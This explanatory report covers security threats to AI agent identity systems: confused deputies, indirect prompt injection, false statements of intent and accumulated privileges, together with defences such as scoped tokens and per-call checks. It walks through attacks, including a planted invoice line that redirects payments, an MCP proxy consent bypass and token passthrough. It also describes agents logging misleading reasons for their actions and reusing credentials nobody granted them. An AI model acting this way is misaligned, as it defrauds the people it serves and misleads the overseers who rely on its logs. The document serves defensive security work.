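# Threats to AI agent identity systems: confused deputies, false statements of intent and accumulated privileges

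## How an AI agent gets its authority, and three ways it is misused

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. If the model chooses to search a mailbox, change a database record or pay a bill, the software sends the request to the mail server, database or bank. Those services require proof of identity and permission, so the agent needs a credential, such as a token, key or session, that supplies one or both. The accounts, credentials and rules used to manage this access make up an agent identity system.

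Such a system can fail even when nobody steals a password or breaks any encryption. A person who lacks permission to use a resource may get the agent to use its own permission for them, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. The agent may report a purpose other than the one driving its action. It may also keep a permission long after the reason for granting it has gone. In all three cases, the credential can be genuine and the service that checks it can work as designed. Researchers and vendors disagree about where the defence belongs. Some would narrow what the credential allows, and some would check each action outside the model. Others would compare actions with what the user wanted, or train the model to resist manipulation. Most proposals combine these approaches.

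### Credentials, permissions and tool calls

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a cooking assistant to explain how an agent works. The user types "find me a healthy dinner recipe and order the ingredients." The model searches a recipe database, reads the results, asks the user to pick a dish, fetches the ingredient list, checks the pantry inventory and orders what is missing. Most of these steps are tool calls, which are structured requests that name an operation and its arguments. The model only writes the request; a host program runs it and returns the result as more text. In the paper's notation, the model draws its next action from f(· | p, Tr, M), where p is the user's prompt, Tr is the record of earlier actions and their results, and M is whatever the agent has stored from previous sessions. The next action depends on all three, so a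 sentence on a recipe website can influence it just as a sentence from the user can.

When a tool call reaches a service, authentication establishes who or what is making the request, and authorisation decides whether that requester may do this particular thing. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that an agent can authenticate with a valid token and still lack delegated authority for a specific request. They call any party whose identity or authority bears on the call a principal, and they count five layers of principals: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tools. Authority should begin with the human and pass down by delegation, in which one principal gives another permission to act for it and both remain identifiable.

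Help Net Security's *Your IAM was built for humans, AI agents don’t care* notes that an agent acting for a user involves two identities, but most identity and access management (IAM) systems track only one. The agent acts with the user's permissions, which are often broad and set up in advance, and the system can't monitor what the agent does at each step.

Agents get such broad access largely because it is convenient to grant. Auth0's *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks*, a post from a company that sells authorisation software, says the easiest way to connect an agent to a calendar or chat service is to give it the user's own token. A vice-president of finance who does this so that an agent can check today's meetings also gives it every e-mail, the power to alter the calendar and all the documents in an online drive. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol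 (MCP), a standard interface between models and outside services, in which one server offers a bundle of tools. According to *AI Identity* (2026), an agent that authenticates to such a server implicitly gains access to every tool on it, because the server doesn't check credentials separately for each one. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share that act on the world.

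More careful engineering would remove only part of the problem. A conventional program performs operations its developers knew when they wrote it, but an agent works out its steps after it receives the task and may combine tools in an order nobody planned. An operator who has to set permissions before the task exists has a strong incentive to grant enough access for the broadest task that seems plausible.

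The result is usually ambient authority, meaning permission that applies to whatever a program does, without the program specifying which of its rights it is using or on whose behalf. An agent with the finance executive's token sends the same credential whether it is checking a meeting or forwarding a contract.

### Hardy's compiler

Ambient authority was a danger before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, tells what he called a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

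Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. When they ran it, they could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler was stored in a system directory named SYSX. Tymshare's engineers had altered it to collect statistics on which features of the programming language people used and write them to a file in SYSX called STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its home directory, SYSX. That directory also held BILL, the file with the billing information.

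A customer learned the name of the billing file, BILL, and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The customer had no permission to write to BILL. The compiler passed the name to the operating system to open for output, and the operating system opened the file because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX. The debugging output overwrote the billing information.

Hardy considered the obvious repairs and rejected them. The compiler could not refuse file names in other directories, because customers had good reasons to send output there. It could not refuse SYSX by name, because that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some people had legitimate access to the directory anyway. Refusing only BILL would have left other sensitive files exposed. Hardy argued that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the engineers added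 the licence. The compiler "serves two masters", he wrote. It should have used the licence to write statistics and the customer's own rights to write debugging output, but it had no way to tell the operating system which to apply.

Tymshare first added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities. This solved the compiler's problem, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and other things besides files needed protection. Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability in this sense is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants specified rights over it; the term is unrelated to how able an AI model is. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the customer would hand it another for the debugging output. A customer without rights over the billing file would have no capability for it to hand over.

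### Two cases under one name

Siu and colleagues turn the same situation into a formal condition. They represent permissions as a graph G = (S, R). S is the set of sources, which includes users, files, databases, tools and the agent itself, and R is the set of permitted pairs: if (user A, calendar A) is in R, user A may open that calendar. A confused deputy attack occurs when the agent's action accesses a target for which

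(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R

where the user is the authenticated person who started the task. Their example is an employee who types "show me all employee salaries". The employee has no right to the personnel database. The agent does, because it performs administrative tasks there. If it runs the query, both halves of the condition hold and the agent has acted on them. Put the customer, the compiler and the billing file in place of the employee, the agent and the database, and the formula describes Tymshare.

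Much recent writing uses "confused deputy" for a different event. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines a confused deputy as an agent with legitimate authority that an attacker manipulates through injected content: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), Mellafe Zuvic uses "the classic confused-deputy pattern" to describe attacker-controlled input inducing a privileged component to misuse its authority. (The capabilities in that title are the tools that a software framework exposes to a model, not Hardy's references.) The attacker in his threat model controls content such as a web page, an e-mail or a support ticket, but cannot change the code. The attacker might try to redirect payouts to another account. If the user who gave the agent its task is allowed to change payout accounts, (user, target) is in R, and the formal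 condition above does not detect the attack.

Two cases fit a broad sense of "confused deputy", a program that uses its own authority on behalf of a party that lacks it. In the case of the overreaching user, that party is the user, who asks the agent for something they are not allowed to have. In the case of the planted instruction, the user has the right, but the request comes from text written by a third party who lacks it. Security researchers call this second technique indirect prompt injection. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's wishes, and it is indirect when it arrives in material the agent reads.

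Siu and colleagues distinguish the two and give indirect prompt injection its own test. An action meets the test if some input that worked as an instruction for it came from outside the set of authenticated sources and the action also fails to serve the user's objective, which they write as H_a = 0. A recipe that says to bake at 350°F is an instruction from an unauthenticated source, but following it is what the user wanted, so only the first condition is met. Both are met if the user asks for a summary of the day's messages and the agent follows an e-mail telling it to send all customer data to an outside address.

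The tests also require very different information. For the overreaching user, a system has to identify who started the task and look up two entries in a permission table. For the planted instruction, it has to identify which piece of text caused the model to act and determine whether the action serves a goal the user expressed in ordinary language. Siu and colleagues treat both as ideal functions that real systems can only approximate, and they describe tracing an action to the text that caused it as an open problem in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

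One of their own examples shows how delicate the second judgement is. The cooking assistant, told to order ingredients, finds an instruction on the recipe site to use a particular payment card. They count this as a violation because only the user should choose the card, even though paying for the ingredients serves the task. Yet the clause on sources in their combined definition of a secure action accepts an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the user's objective, so it would allow the site to choose the card. This inconsistency matters because an attacker can exploit the same judgement by making a harmful step look like part of the task.

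Surapani and colleagues use two graphs to show why one kind of record cannot settle both cases. The delegation graph shows who holds authority and who passed it to whom, while the provenance graph shows where each piece of content came from and where it can flow. The overreaching user is visible in the delegation graph. A planted instruction shows up only in the provenance graph; the delegation graph looks normal because the user did delegate and the agent does hold the right. A mailbox belongs in both graphs because the agent needs permission to open it and strangers can leave text in it.

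Treating the cases as the same therefore causes practical problems. If a company makes its agent run every query with the permissions of the person asking, the salary request fails, but the redirected payout still succeeds because the person asking was allowed to redirect payouts. Hardy's remedy has a similar limit. The compiler received the file name as a separate argument, so it was clear who had supplied it, and the customer could have supplied a capability instead. But an agent that has good reason to hold a capability to edit payout accounts can still be prompted to use it by text it should not follow.

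### A bookkeeping assistant

An invented example shows how the failures combine. A small firm uses a bookkeeping assistant that can read mail, edit supplier records and pay invoices. On Monday its user, who runs the accounts, asks it to correct several suppliers' addresses. The system asks for approval before the first edit, the user gives it, and the system stores the answer as permission to edit supplier records. On Friday the user asks for a summary of the week's invoices. One invoice contains a line, not written by the supplier, saying that the supplier has changed banks and that the account number on file should be replaced with a new one.

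The assistant reads the invoice and issues a tool call that replaces the account number. The tool exists, the number has the right format, and the credential is valid, so nothing is wrong with the call itself. The assistant logs the reason for the change as "routine supplier update". Because Monday's permission is still in force, the software does not ask the user. The summary arrives a moment later and may be entirely accurate. The next time the firm pays this supplier, the money goes to the attacker.

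The change to the record is a case of the confused deputy, caused by a planted instruction. The assistant used its own authority to edit supplier records for whoever wrote the line in the invoice. That person had no right to edit anything, though the user did. The user asked only for a summary, so the edit plainly doesn't serve the task, and the test that Siu and colleagues propose is easy to apply. If the user had said "process this week's invoices", an observer could argue that making sure the bank details are correct is part of the job, and the case would look much more like the payment card on the recipe site.

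The log entry is an instance of intent spoofing if an authorisation decision relies on it. An intent claim is an agent's statement of why it wants to take an action, used as an input to authorisation. Intent spoofing is an intent claim that does not match what is driving the action. A false reason that is read only in a later audit is just a bad record, but if the firm exempts routine updates from review, calling the change routine helps it avoid review. The assistant need not intend to deceive, since the planted line may have described the change as routine and the model may simply have repeated it. Intent spoofing does not require an attacker either. Siu and colleagues imagine the cooking assistant drifting from its task and adding a skillet to the shopping cart because the recipe recommends a brand of pan. If it gave "dinner ingredients" as the reason, the claim would be false with no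 hostile party involved.

Monday's permission is residual authority, meaning permission that still works after the task or circumstances that justified it have ended. The user approved some address corrections, but the software kept a broader permission with no end date and no limit on which suppliers it covered. A single leftover permission adds little, but they pile up when every new task adds one and no routine removes any. Privilege accumulation is this growth over time in what an agent can do. It can also happen through memory. Siu and colleagues describe an agent that sees an administrator's credentials while debugging in a development environment on day one and reuses them on day five for an unrelated check in the production environment, the live system. Tests that clear an agent's memory between tasks cannot catch this kind of reuse.

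In the bookkeeping case, the failures also make each other harder to catch. If Monday's permission had expired, the software would have asked the user on Friday to approve a "routine supplier update". The user would have had a fair chance of noticing the problem if the request had said truthfully that the new bank details were prompted by an incoming invoice. An expiry date protects the firm less if the agent writes the explanation that a person reads before renewing the permission.

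### Where OWASP places these failures

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit body known for its ranked lists of software security risks. OWASP (2025) drew on more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners for its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which it published on 9 December 2025. The third entry, ASI03, is "Identity and Privilege Abuse", and it has become the usual heading for the problems described here. (ASI stands for Agentic Security Initiative, the OWASP group behind the list.)

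Sotiropoulos (2026), the list's co-lead, summarises ASI03 in his slides *Agentic Security* as what happens "when an agent inherits more authority than it should have". Agents reuse credentials that they find in their context, their memory or tool responses, and those credentials then pass from one task or agent to another. In his example, a coding assistant holds a powerful token for GitHub, a site where developers store code. During a handoff, the token leaks to a coordinating agent that should have few privileges. An attacker sends that agent a crafted request, and it uses the token to publish or delete a private repository. Sotiropoulos calls the coordinating agent a confused deputy. Since the attacker makes the request directly, this case is close to that of the overreaching user, though here the agent should never have had the authority.

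The bookkeeping assistant fits less neatly, because it inherited nothing from another agent and its user meant it to be able to edit supplier records. OWASP's list puts the planted line under ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, which covers attackers who hide new goals in e-mails, PDFs and other documents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), the post that launched the list, likewise separates hidden prompts that make an assistant leak data (ASI01) from leaked credentials that let an agent exceed its intended scope (ASI03). The edit could also count as ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation, which includes harmful sequences of actions that stay within policy and use the right permissions.

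ASI03 covers Monday's leftover approval more directly. The overview in the slides, labelled "Release Candidate", lists cached credentials, inherited roles and unintended delegated scopes as the routes to abuse. Auth0 includes confused deputy attacks, credentials cached across sessions and time-of-check/time-of-use problems in the category. In a time-of-check/time-of-use problem, a system checks a permission and relies on the result later, after the circumstances have changed. An approval from Monday that allows a different edit on Friday is the same fault over a longer period. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, a vendor's glossary entry, adds false identities, such as an attacker's agent registered as "Admin Helper" so that others will trust it.

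Of the three misuses, intent spoofing fits ASI03 least well. The nearest example in Sotiropoulos's slides is listed under ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation. In that example, a poisoned memory entry corrupts an assistant's check of a supplier payment, the assistant reports that the payment is safe because "policy requirements were verified", and a finance operator approves the fraudulent payment. ASI03 seems a better fit when the false statement misleads an authorisation system rather than a person, and *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) comes close to saying so in a rule for auditors. Under this rule, an auditor looks for a step in the agent's reasoning that claims extra privilege or bypasses a confirmation, traces the claim back to forged context, poisoned memory or an invalid delegation, and then looks for a high-privilege action outside the agent's expected permissions.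 Even this rule might not catch the bookkeeping assistant, because Monday's approval put edits to supplier records inside its recorded permissions, and an auditor who used that record as the standard would find no violation.

The overlaps matter to anyone who counts incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) applies ASI03 to any abuse of delegation, credentials, authorisation, identity or inherited privileges, and allows an incident to have several OWASP codes. All 451 of its records within the scope of OWASP's list have at least one code. The fraud at the bookkeeping firm could reasonably have four, and a reader could not tell from the ASI03 label alone whether the cause was a planted line, a false reason or an approval that nobody had withdrawn.

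## The case for giving each agent its own identity and narrow credentials

If the bookkeeping assistant changes the supplier's bank details under its user's login, the firm's log will list the user as the one who made the change and won't show that software did it. Many specialists in identity systems would first fix this by giving each agent an identity separate from any person's, and credentials that cover only the current task and soon expire.

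### What goes wrong when an agent borrows a login

The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) calls credential sharing between people and agents the most pressing security threat to agent systems today. The foundation is a non-profit that maintains standards for signing in to online services, and it was responding to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Members of its AI identity group report that private equity firms let assistants read merger documents through partners' accounts, and that insurers' agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The logs then attribute the agents' work to people. The response names no firms and gives no counts, so it is better evidence that the practice exists than of how common it is.

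The foundation's most important recommendation is that "agents must have distinct identities, not borrowed credentials." An agent with a person's login can do everything the person can, so the firm can't give the agent fewer permissions. An investigator who finds a bad transaction can't tell whether the person or the agent made it. To stop the agent, the firm has to change the password or end the session, which locks the person out too. Tools for detecting break-ins also work less well, because they are designed for credentials that each belong to one actor with steady habits.

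Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo take the same position in *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST post. They want organisations to treat agents as "first-class entities", with permissions tied to the person or system that operates them. Most of the practices they criticise are old, such as shared passwords, keys that stay valid for years, and access far wider than the job requires. They think existing standards can handle many business uses. They worry more about consumer agents, because a shop or bank has little control over the identity of a customer's agent. If the customer has given the agent their password, the bank may be unable to tell the agent from the customer.

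NIST has yet to turn this position into guidance. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asked industry basic questions in a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). One was whether the data that identifies an agent should be fixed or last only as long as a task. Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the notice for a conference talk in November, reports more than 600 formal responses and mentions a planned project to demonstrate the technology. In November the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"), still listed its status as soliciting comments and left open whether the work should take the form of a demonstration.

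### How a delegated token works

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) say an outside service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that the agent has permission for the specific action. They build on OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a user give an app access to, for example, their calendar. In OAuth, a program asks an authorisation server for access, the user consents, and the server issues a token that the program shows to the service. They add an identity token for the agent and a delegation token, which the user signs. The delegation token refers to the identities of both the user and the agent, and can state what the user has permitted and when that permission ends.

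For the bookkeeping assistant, the firm would first register the program with its authorisation server, so that it has an identifier and a secret key of its own. On Friday the user signs in and asks for the summary. The assistant sends the server proof that the user has signed in and proof of its own identity, and asks for a token to read invoices. This step is OAuth token exchange. The server checks both proofs, compares the request with its rules for this user and this agent, and issues a fresh token with fields like these:

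| Field | Value for Friday's task | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (iss) | The firm's authorisation server | Identifies whose signature to check |
| Subject (sub) | The user who runs the accounts | Names the person whose authority is in use |
| Actor (act) | The bookkeeping assistant | Names the program making the request |
| Audience (aud) | The invoice mailbox | Names the only service that should accept the token |
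| Scope (scope) | Read invoices | Lists the permitted operations |
| Expiry (exp) | Five minutes after issue | Ends the permission |
| Token ID (jti) | A unique number | Lets a log entry refer to this token |

The mailbox checks the token's signature, audience, expiry and scope, and returns the messages. The planted line then causes the assistant to try to change the supplier's account number. The supplier-records service rejects the token because it was issued for the mailbox.

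The assistant can still go back to the authorisation server and ask for a token to edit supplier records. If the firm's rule lets the assistant edit those records for this user at any time, the server issues the token and the fraud goes ahead. The server refuses if the user's delegation covers only Friday's summary.

Somebody therefore has to turn "summarise the week's invoices" into a list of permissions. South and colleagues would base enforcement on resources, such as directories and databases, because an administrator can list them and ordinary software can apply the list. Tasks are much harder to define in advance. They suggest having a language model draft the resource rules from the user's plain instructions, for the user to approve. They concede that users may overlook mistakes in a long policy and that an injected instruction could widen it.

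Scopes are also often coarse. A scope such as "edit supplier records" covers both addresses and bank accounts. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that allows finer detail. With it, Monday's token could have permitted changes only to the address field of the suppliers the user had named.

The token names both the user and the agent so that a service can record who was involved and check that both have permission. If the service checked only the agent's permissions, an agent with access to salary data would give the employee everyone's salary, even though the employee has no right to see it and the agent has its own identity.

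If the assistant starts a sub-agent to extract totals from PDF files, the exchange repeats. The new token names the sub-agent as the actor and keeps the assistant inside that field as the previous actor. The new token should also grant fewer permissions, so the sub-agent might get read access to only three files. This follows the rule of attenuation, under which each delegation may narrow authority but never widen it. The token exchange standard can record the chain of actors, but it does not require anyone to narrow permissions. Under the standard, services should treat earlier actors as information only and base access decisions on the user and the current actor. The OpenID Foundation warns that without attenuation, an agent that can impersonate both a mail agent and a finance agent has the access of both.

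Short expiry limits how long a thief can use a copied token. The foundation wants most agent tokens to last minutes, but its members have seen production systems that stored four-month tokens for agents to use. Many tokens work for whoever presents them, so NIST also recommends tying a token to a key that its rightful user holds.

### The proxy flaw in the Model Context Protocol

A shared identity can cause a confused-deputy attack even when every language model works correctly. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes such an attack involving proxy servers, which connect agent programs to an outside service such as an online drive. In OAuth, a client is a program that asks for access, and each client has an identifier. A proxy may serve many clients but present one fixed identifier to the drive's authorisation server, which therefore cannot tell the clients apart.

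The user first connects an honest client through the proxy. The drive's authorisation server shows a consent screen, the user agrees, and the server leaves a cookie in the browser that records consent for the proxy's identifier. The proxy accepts registrations automatically, so an attacker then registers a new client with a return address that the attacker controls. The attacker sends the user a link that starts an authorisation request for the new client. When the user clicks it, the browser sends the old cookie, and the drive's server recognises the proxy's identifier and skips the consent screen. The proxy's authorisation code goes to the attacker's address, and the attacker trades it for a token that gives access to the drive as the user.

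The user had consented to a different program, but the drive's server recorded the consent against the proxy because the proxy was the only party visible to it. Programs that share one identity create the same problem as people who share a login.

The prescribed fix is for the proxy itself to ask the user for consent. It must keep a list of the clients each user has approved and check that list before contacting the outside service. Its consent page must name the client, the permissions it wants and the address that will receive the token. The proxy must check that this address exactly matches the registered one. It must set the cookie or session that tracks the request only after the user approves, since an attacker could otherwise use a crafted link to skip the consent page.

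Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the current specification, requires this consent for proxies with a fixed identifier. This version of the specification, dated 28 July 2026, also deprecates the automatic registration method that the attack relies on, but the flaw remains in proxies that still support it. A great deal of software depends on these rules. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits.

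The specification also forbids token passthrough, in which an MCP server forwards a token it received from a client to another service. Suppose the mail server forwarded the assistant's token to the firm's payment service, which accepted it. An attacker who broke into the mail server could then use any token that arrived there to make payments. The payment service might also log the wrong party as the source of the request, and either service's limits on particular clients might not work. The specification requires a server to reject any token that was not issued for it. To call another service, the server must use a separate token from that service's authorisation server. Clients must state which server a token is for when they request it.

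This protection does not separate tools on the same server. The audience field is the same for all of them, so only a narrow scope can let an agent read invoices without also letting it pay them.

### What current frameworks leave out

The parts described so far are mature, but *Delegation Without Trust* found little sign of them in the software that developers use to build agents. Panduranga Sai Varma Dantuluri and Jyotirmoy Sundi, who wrote it, work for VotalAI, which sells a product to fill this gap. They assume that an attacker controls everything the model writes, and ask whether the agent can then exceed its delegated authority. Besides the confused deputy, they consider a stolen token, injected text that pushes an agent into wider permissions, and a compromised sub-agent. They derive eight requirements from these attacks.

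The paper compares the requirements with the default settings of four widely used systems. The LangGraph test ran a real workflow, with a scripted agent in place of a model, to see whether forbidden tool calls went through. The assessment of CrewAI and AutoGen is based on their code, and that of MCP on its July 2026 specification. The paper also judges which of nine existing standards could meet each requirement.

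| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | MCP | Standards that provide it in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every delegation traceable to a human grant | No | Partly | Token exchange, macaroons, Biscuit |
| Authority can only narrow | No | No | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| Token works only for its holder | No | Partly | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP |
| Short-lived credentials | No | Yes | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, SPIFFE, MCP |
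| Automatic key rotation | No | Partly | SPIFFE |
| Prompt revocation | No | Partly | None |
| Tamper-evident audit | No | No | None |
| Decisions made outside the model | No | Partly | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit |

Macaroons and Biscuit are token formats that let a holder add restrictions but not remove them. SPIFFE gives running programs cryptographic identities, and mutual TLS and DPoP tie a token to a key. No single standard does all of this, and Dantuluri and Sundi found no agreed way to combine these technologies when one agent delegates to another.

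The entries for MCP are less reliable than the rest because the paper rates the protocol twice, once beside the frameworks and once beside the standards, and the ratings disagree on key rotation, revocation and audit. The three frameworks are not presented as authorisation systems, so their blank column mostly shows how much they leave to developers. MCP deployments may be less secure than the specification suggests. *Delegation Without Trust* cites a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers, in which more than 40% exposed tools without authentication. All 119 OAuth servers they tested had at least one flaw.

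To show that the parts can work together, Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a broker of about 160 lines of Python that sits between agents and tools. Whenever one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a new token that is narrower, short-lived and tied to the receiving agent, and it checks the token again at every tool call. The broker blocked all four attacks that had succeeded against a baseline system, which gave one broad credential to every agent and let the model decide what was allowed. It also withstood 11 attacks on its own design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens.

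In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 available actions with the broad credential, but an average of 1.5 through the broker. That average is the size of the sub-tasks in the simulation. More importantly, it stays the same when the firm connects more systems, while the reach of a broad credential grows with each one. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a language model call takes.

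The paper's interpretation of its confused deputy result is too broad. The broker has no information about an action's purpose, so it can block misuse only if the action falls outside the grant. Protection against stolen tokens is also conditional, since the paper's tests confirmed that a thief who can also impersonate the agent can use its tokens. The experiments used no live model, and Dantuluri and Sundi have not yet connected the broker to any of the frameworks.

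### Valid credentials for an action nobody requested

Nik Kale, an engineer who contributes to internet standards work on agent identity, makes the main objection in SC Media's *After the identity fix*. A valid token shows a service who is calling and on whose authority, but not whether the user wanted a particular change. In Kale's example, a user asks an agent to summarise a PDF that contains hidden instructions. In the same session, the agent changes a customer's e-mail address to one the attacker controls and triggers a password reset. Kale writes that "nobody asked for any of it", even though the credentials are narrow and short-lived and the record of delegation is complete.

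Kale's example is weak support for the objection, because a credential limited to summarising a PDF would not permit changes to customer records. A defender of narrow credentials can answer that the ones in the example were not narrow enough. The objection is stronger when the task needs the dangerous permission. If the bookkeeper says "process this week's invoices" and the firm lets the assistant update bank details as part of that job, the genuine token permits the change the attacker wants. Kale would attach a signed record of the user's request to each tool call, and others would check the call's actual values against a rule. Both measures would supplement the credential, not replace it.

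South and colleagues reply that a tricked agent still cannot go beyond the resources it has permission to use. How much this limits the damage depends on how narrow the firm made those permissions. An attacker can corrupt only one supplier's address if the agent's token covers nothing else, but can redirect everything the firm pays if the token covers every supplier's bank details. Even tight limits may not hold if the agent can reach other credentials. NIST warns that an agent may find forgotten ones and use them to gain access that nobody gave it.

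A separate identity also helps with attribution, because the log records that the assistant changed the account number while acting for the user. The user is no longer the only suspect, and the firm can suspend the assistant without stopping the accounts department. The log does not show that a line in an invoice caused the change. However, the OpenID Foundation points out that an agent with excessive privileges or unauditable credentials remains a risk even if its model never follows a planted instruction.

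Few organisations seem to have got even this far. Surapani and colleagues wanted every consequential action by an agent to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments that reliably achieve all three from end to end.

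## The case for checking every action outside the model

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that OAuth scopes name an operation, such as starting a transfer, but do not specify its values. A genuine token can therefore permit the change an attacker wants. For this reason, many security engineers treat the model as an untrusted component that can only propose actions. Ordinary code checks each proposed action, including its values, and runs it only if it passes.

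### A rule from 1975

The principle is much older than language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, lists eight design principles for controlling what programs may do with stored information. One of them, complete mediation, is that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." For agents, this means that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering the answer to an earlier check. Monday's approval in the bookkeeping example is one such remembered answer.

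Another of the eight principles is that a program should have no access unless a rule grants it. Mistakes in such rules tend to block legitimate actions, and somebody soon complains, whereas mistakes in a list of forbidden actions tend to allow actions that should be blocked, which may go unnoticed for years.

Capability systems, which Hardy preferred, check each request by requiring the program to present the right capability, so it can't rely on its general authority.

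Surapani and colleagues apply complete mediation to agents by treating the tool call as the moment of authorisation. The operation and its values are not known before then, and soon afterwards a payment, for example, may already have gone through. Their review lists enforcement at the tool call among the field's main unsolved problems.

### What three agent frameworks check by default

A developer who gives an agent a refund tool has decided that the agent may issue refunds, but whether it may send a particular amount to a particular account is a separate decision. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of three widely used software packages: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. He looked for a check that runs after the model writes a tool call and before the call takes effect, examines the actual argument values, and refuses the call if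 anything is wrong. He used a named version of each package so that others could inspect the same lines.

None of the three has such a check by default. LangChain looks up the tool by name, usually confirms that the arguments have the right format, and runs it. Developers can attach code that observes the call, but that code can't reliably block it. They can also add a step for human approval. LlamaIndex confirms that the tool exists and passes on whatever arguments the model supplied. Stripe's toolkit, the one most directly involved with real money, limits the agent to a fixed list of actions and to the permissions of a restricted key. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, customer and redirect address the model supplies.

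A format check can't catch a redirected payment, because the attacker's account number has the same format as the supplier's. To demonstrate this, Mellafe Zuvic connected LangChain to a mock payment system and gave it a fixed tool call that moved payouts to an attacker's account. The call stood in for a compromised model's output, and LangChain carried it out. A companion test with LlamaIndex had the same result.

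The audit covers defaults in public code. Mellafe Zuvic did not attack any live service or examine Stripe's remote server, which may perform more checks. He presents the gap as a documented design choice that leaves the checking to developers, and reports no specific vulnerability. The audit can't show how many developers do that checking.

### ScopeGate and the changed bank account

ScopeGate is the control that Mellafe Zuvic built to fill the gap. It sits between the model and the tools, and no language model takes part in its decisions. For each proposed call it goes through these steps:

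1. **Tool.** If the policy does not list the tool, ScopeGate refuses the call. This also catches misspelled or newly discovered tool names.
2. **Permitted values.** Where the policy restricts an argument, the value must appear on the list for that argument.
3. **Money ceiling.** For payments and refunds, the amount must be a finite number between zero and a set maximum.
4. **Idempotency.** Some tools require an idempotency key, a unique identifier that prevents a repeated request from taking effect twice. The key must come from the trusted part of the application.
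5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate allows only calls that pass every check that applies, and it treats any error along the way as a refusal.

Suppose the bookkeeping firm had installed ScopeGate. On Friday the planted line leads the assistant to propose an edit to the supplier's record. The call passes the first step because correcting records is part of the assistant's job, so the tool is on the list. The second step checks whether the new account number is among those the firm has verified. It isn't, so ScopeGate blocks the call. The assistant's explanation, "routine supplier update", has no effect because the procedure does not take a reason as input, and Monday's approval makes no difference either.

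ScopeGate would also refuse if the supplier really had changed banks. Someone at the firm would have to confirm the new number and add it to the list, as careful accounts departments already do. The published procedure also has a subtler gap because it checks each argument separately. If the firm kept one list of verified accounts for all its suppliers, a dishonest supplier could plant a line that put its own verified number on a competitor's record. To prevent this, the firm would need a rule that ties each account to its owner.

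The protection also depends on where the list comes from. If the firm built it by having the assistant copy account numbers from incoming invoices, an attacker could get a number verified one week and use it the next. Mellafe Zuvic therefore rules out model output as a source for any part of the policy, directly or indirectly. This applies to policies drafted in advance, values loaded at the start of a session and updates during it. The policy must also stay fixed for the whole conversation. The firm then does not have to know why the model misbehaved, because ScopeGate refuses the same proposed call whether it came from a planted instruction or a backdoor in the model's weights.

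In tests, ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attacks, which used tricks such as invisible characters, lookalike letters and wrong data types. The same test suite had earlier exposed a flaw in a prototype, which accepted the special value "not a number" as a payment amount because a simple comparison with the ceiling didn't catch it. Mellafe Zuvic then had another model, GLM-5.2, attack the system for 40 rounds and told it why each refused call was refused. All 29 of its unauthorised attempts failed. Another nine attempts were malformed, and the other two were harmless calls that ScopeGate allowed.

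Mellafe Zuvic acknowledges that these results cover only one set of tricks and one attacker with a small budget. ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls in a control test, but ten is too few to show how often it would block real work.

### CaMeL: a plan that untrusted text cannot change

A firm can list its suppliers' bank accounts, but not every sentence an agent might put in an e-mail or every address it might have to look up. For values that can't be listed, a check can instead verify where the value came from.

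In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting the agent between two models. A privileged model plans and requests actions without reading untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. Google DeepMind developed this design into a full system, CaMeL (2025). Willison (2025) welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after what he called "alarmingly little progress" over two and a half years.

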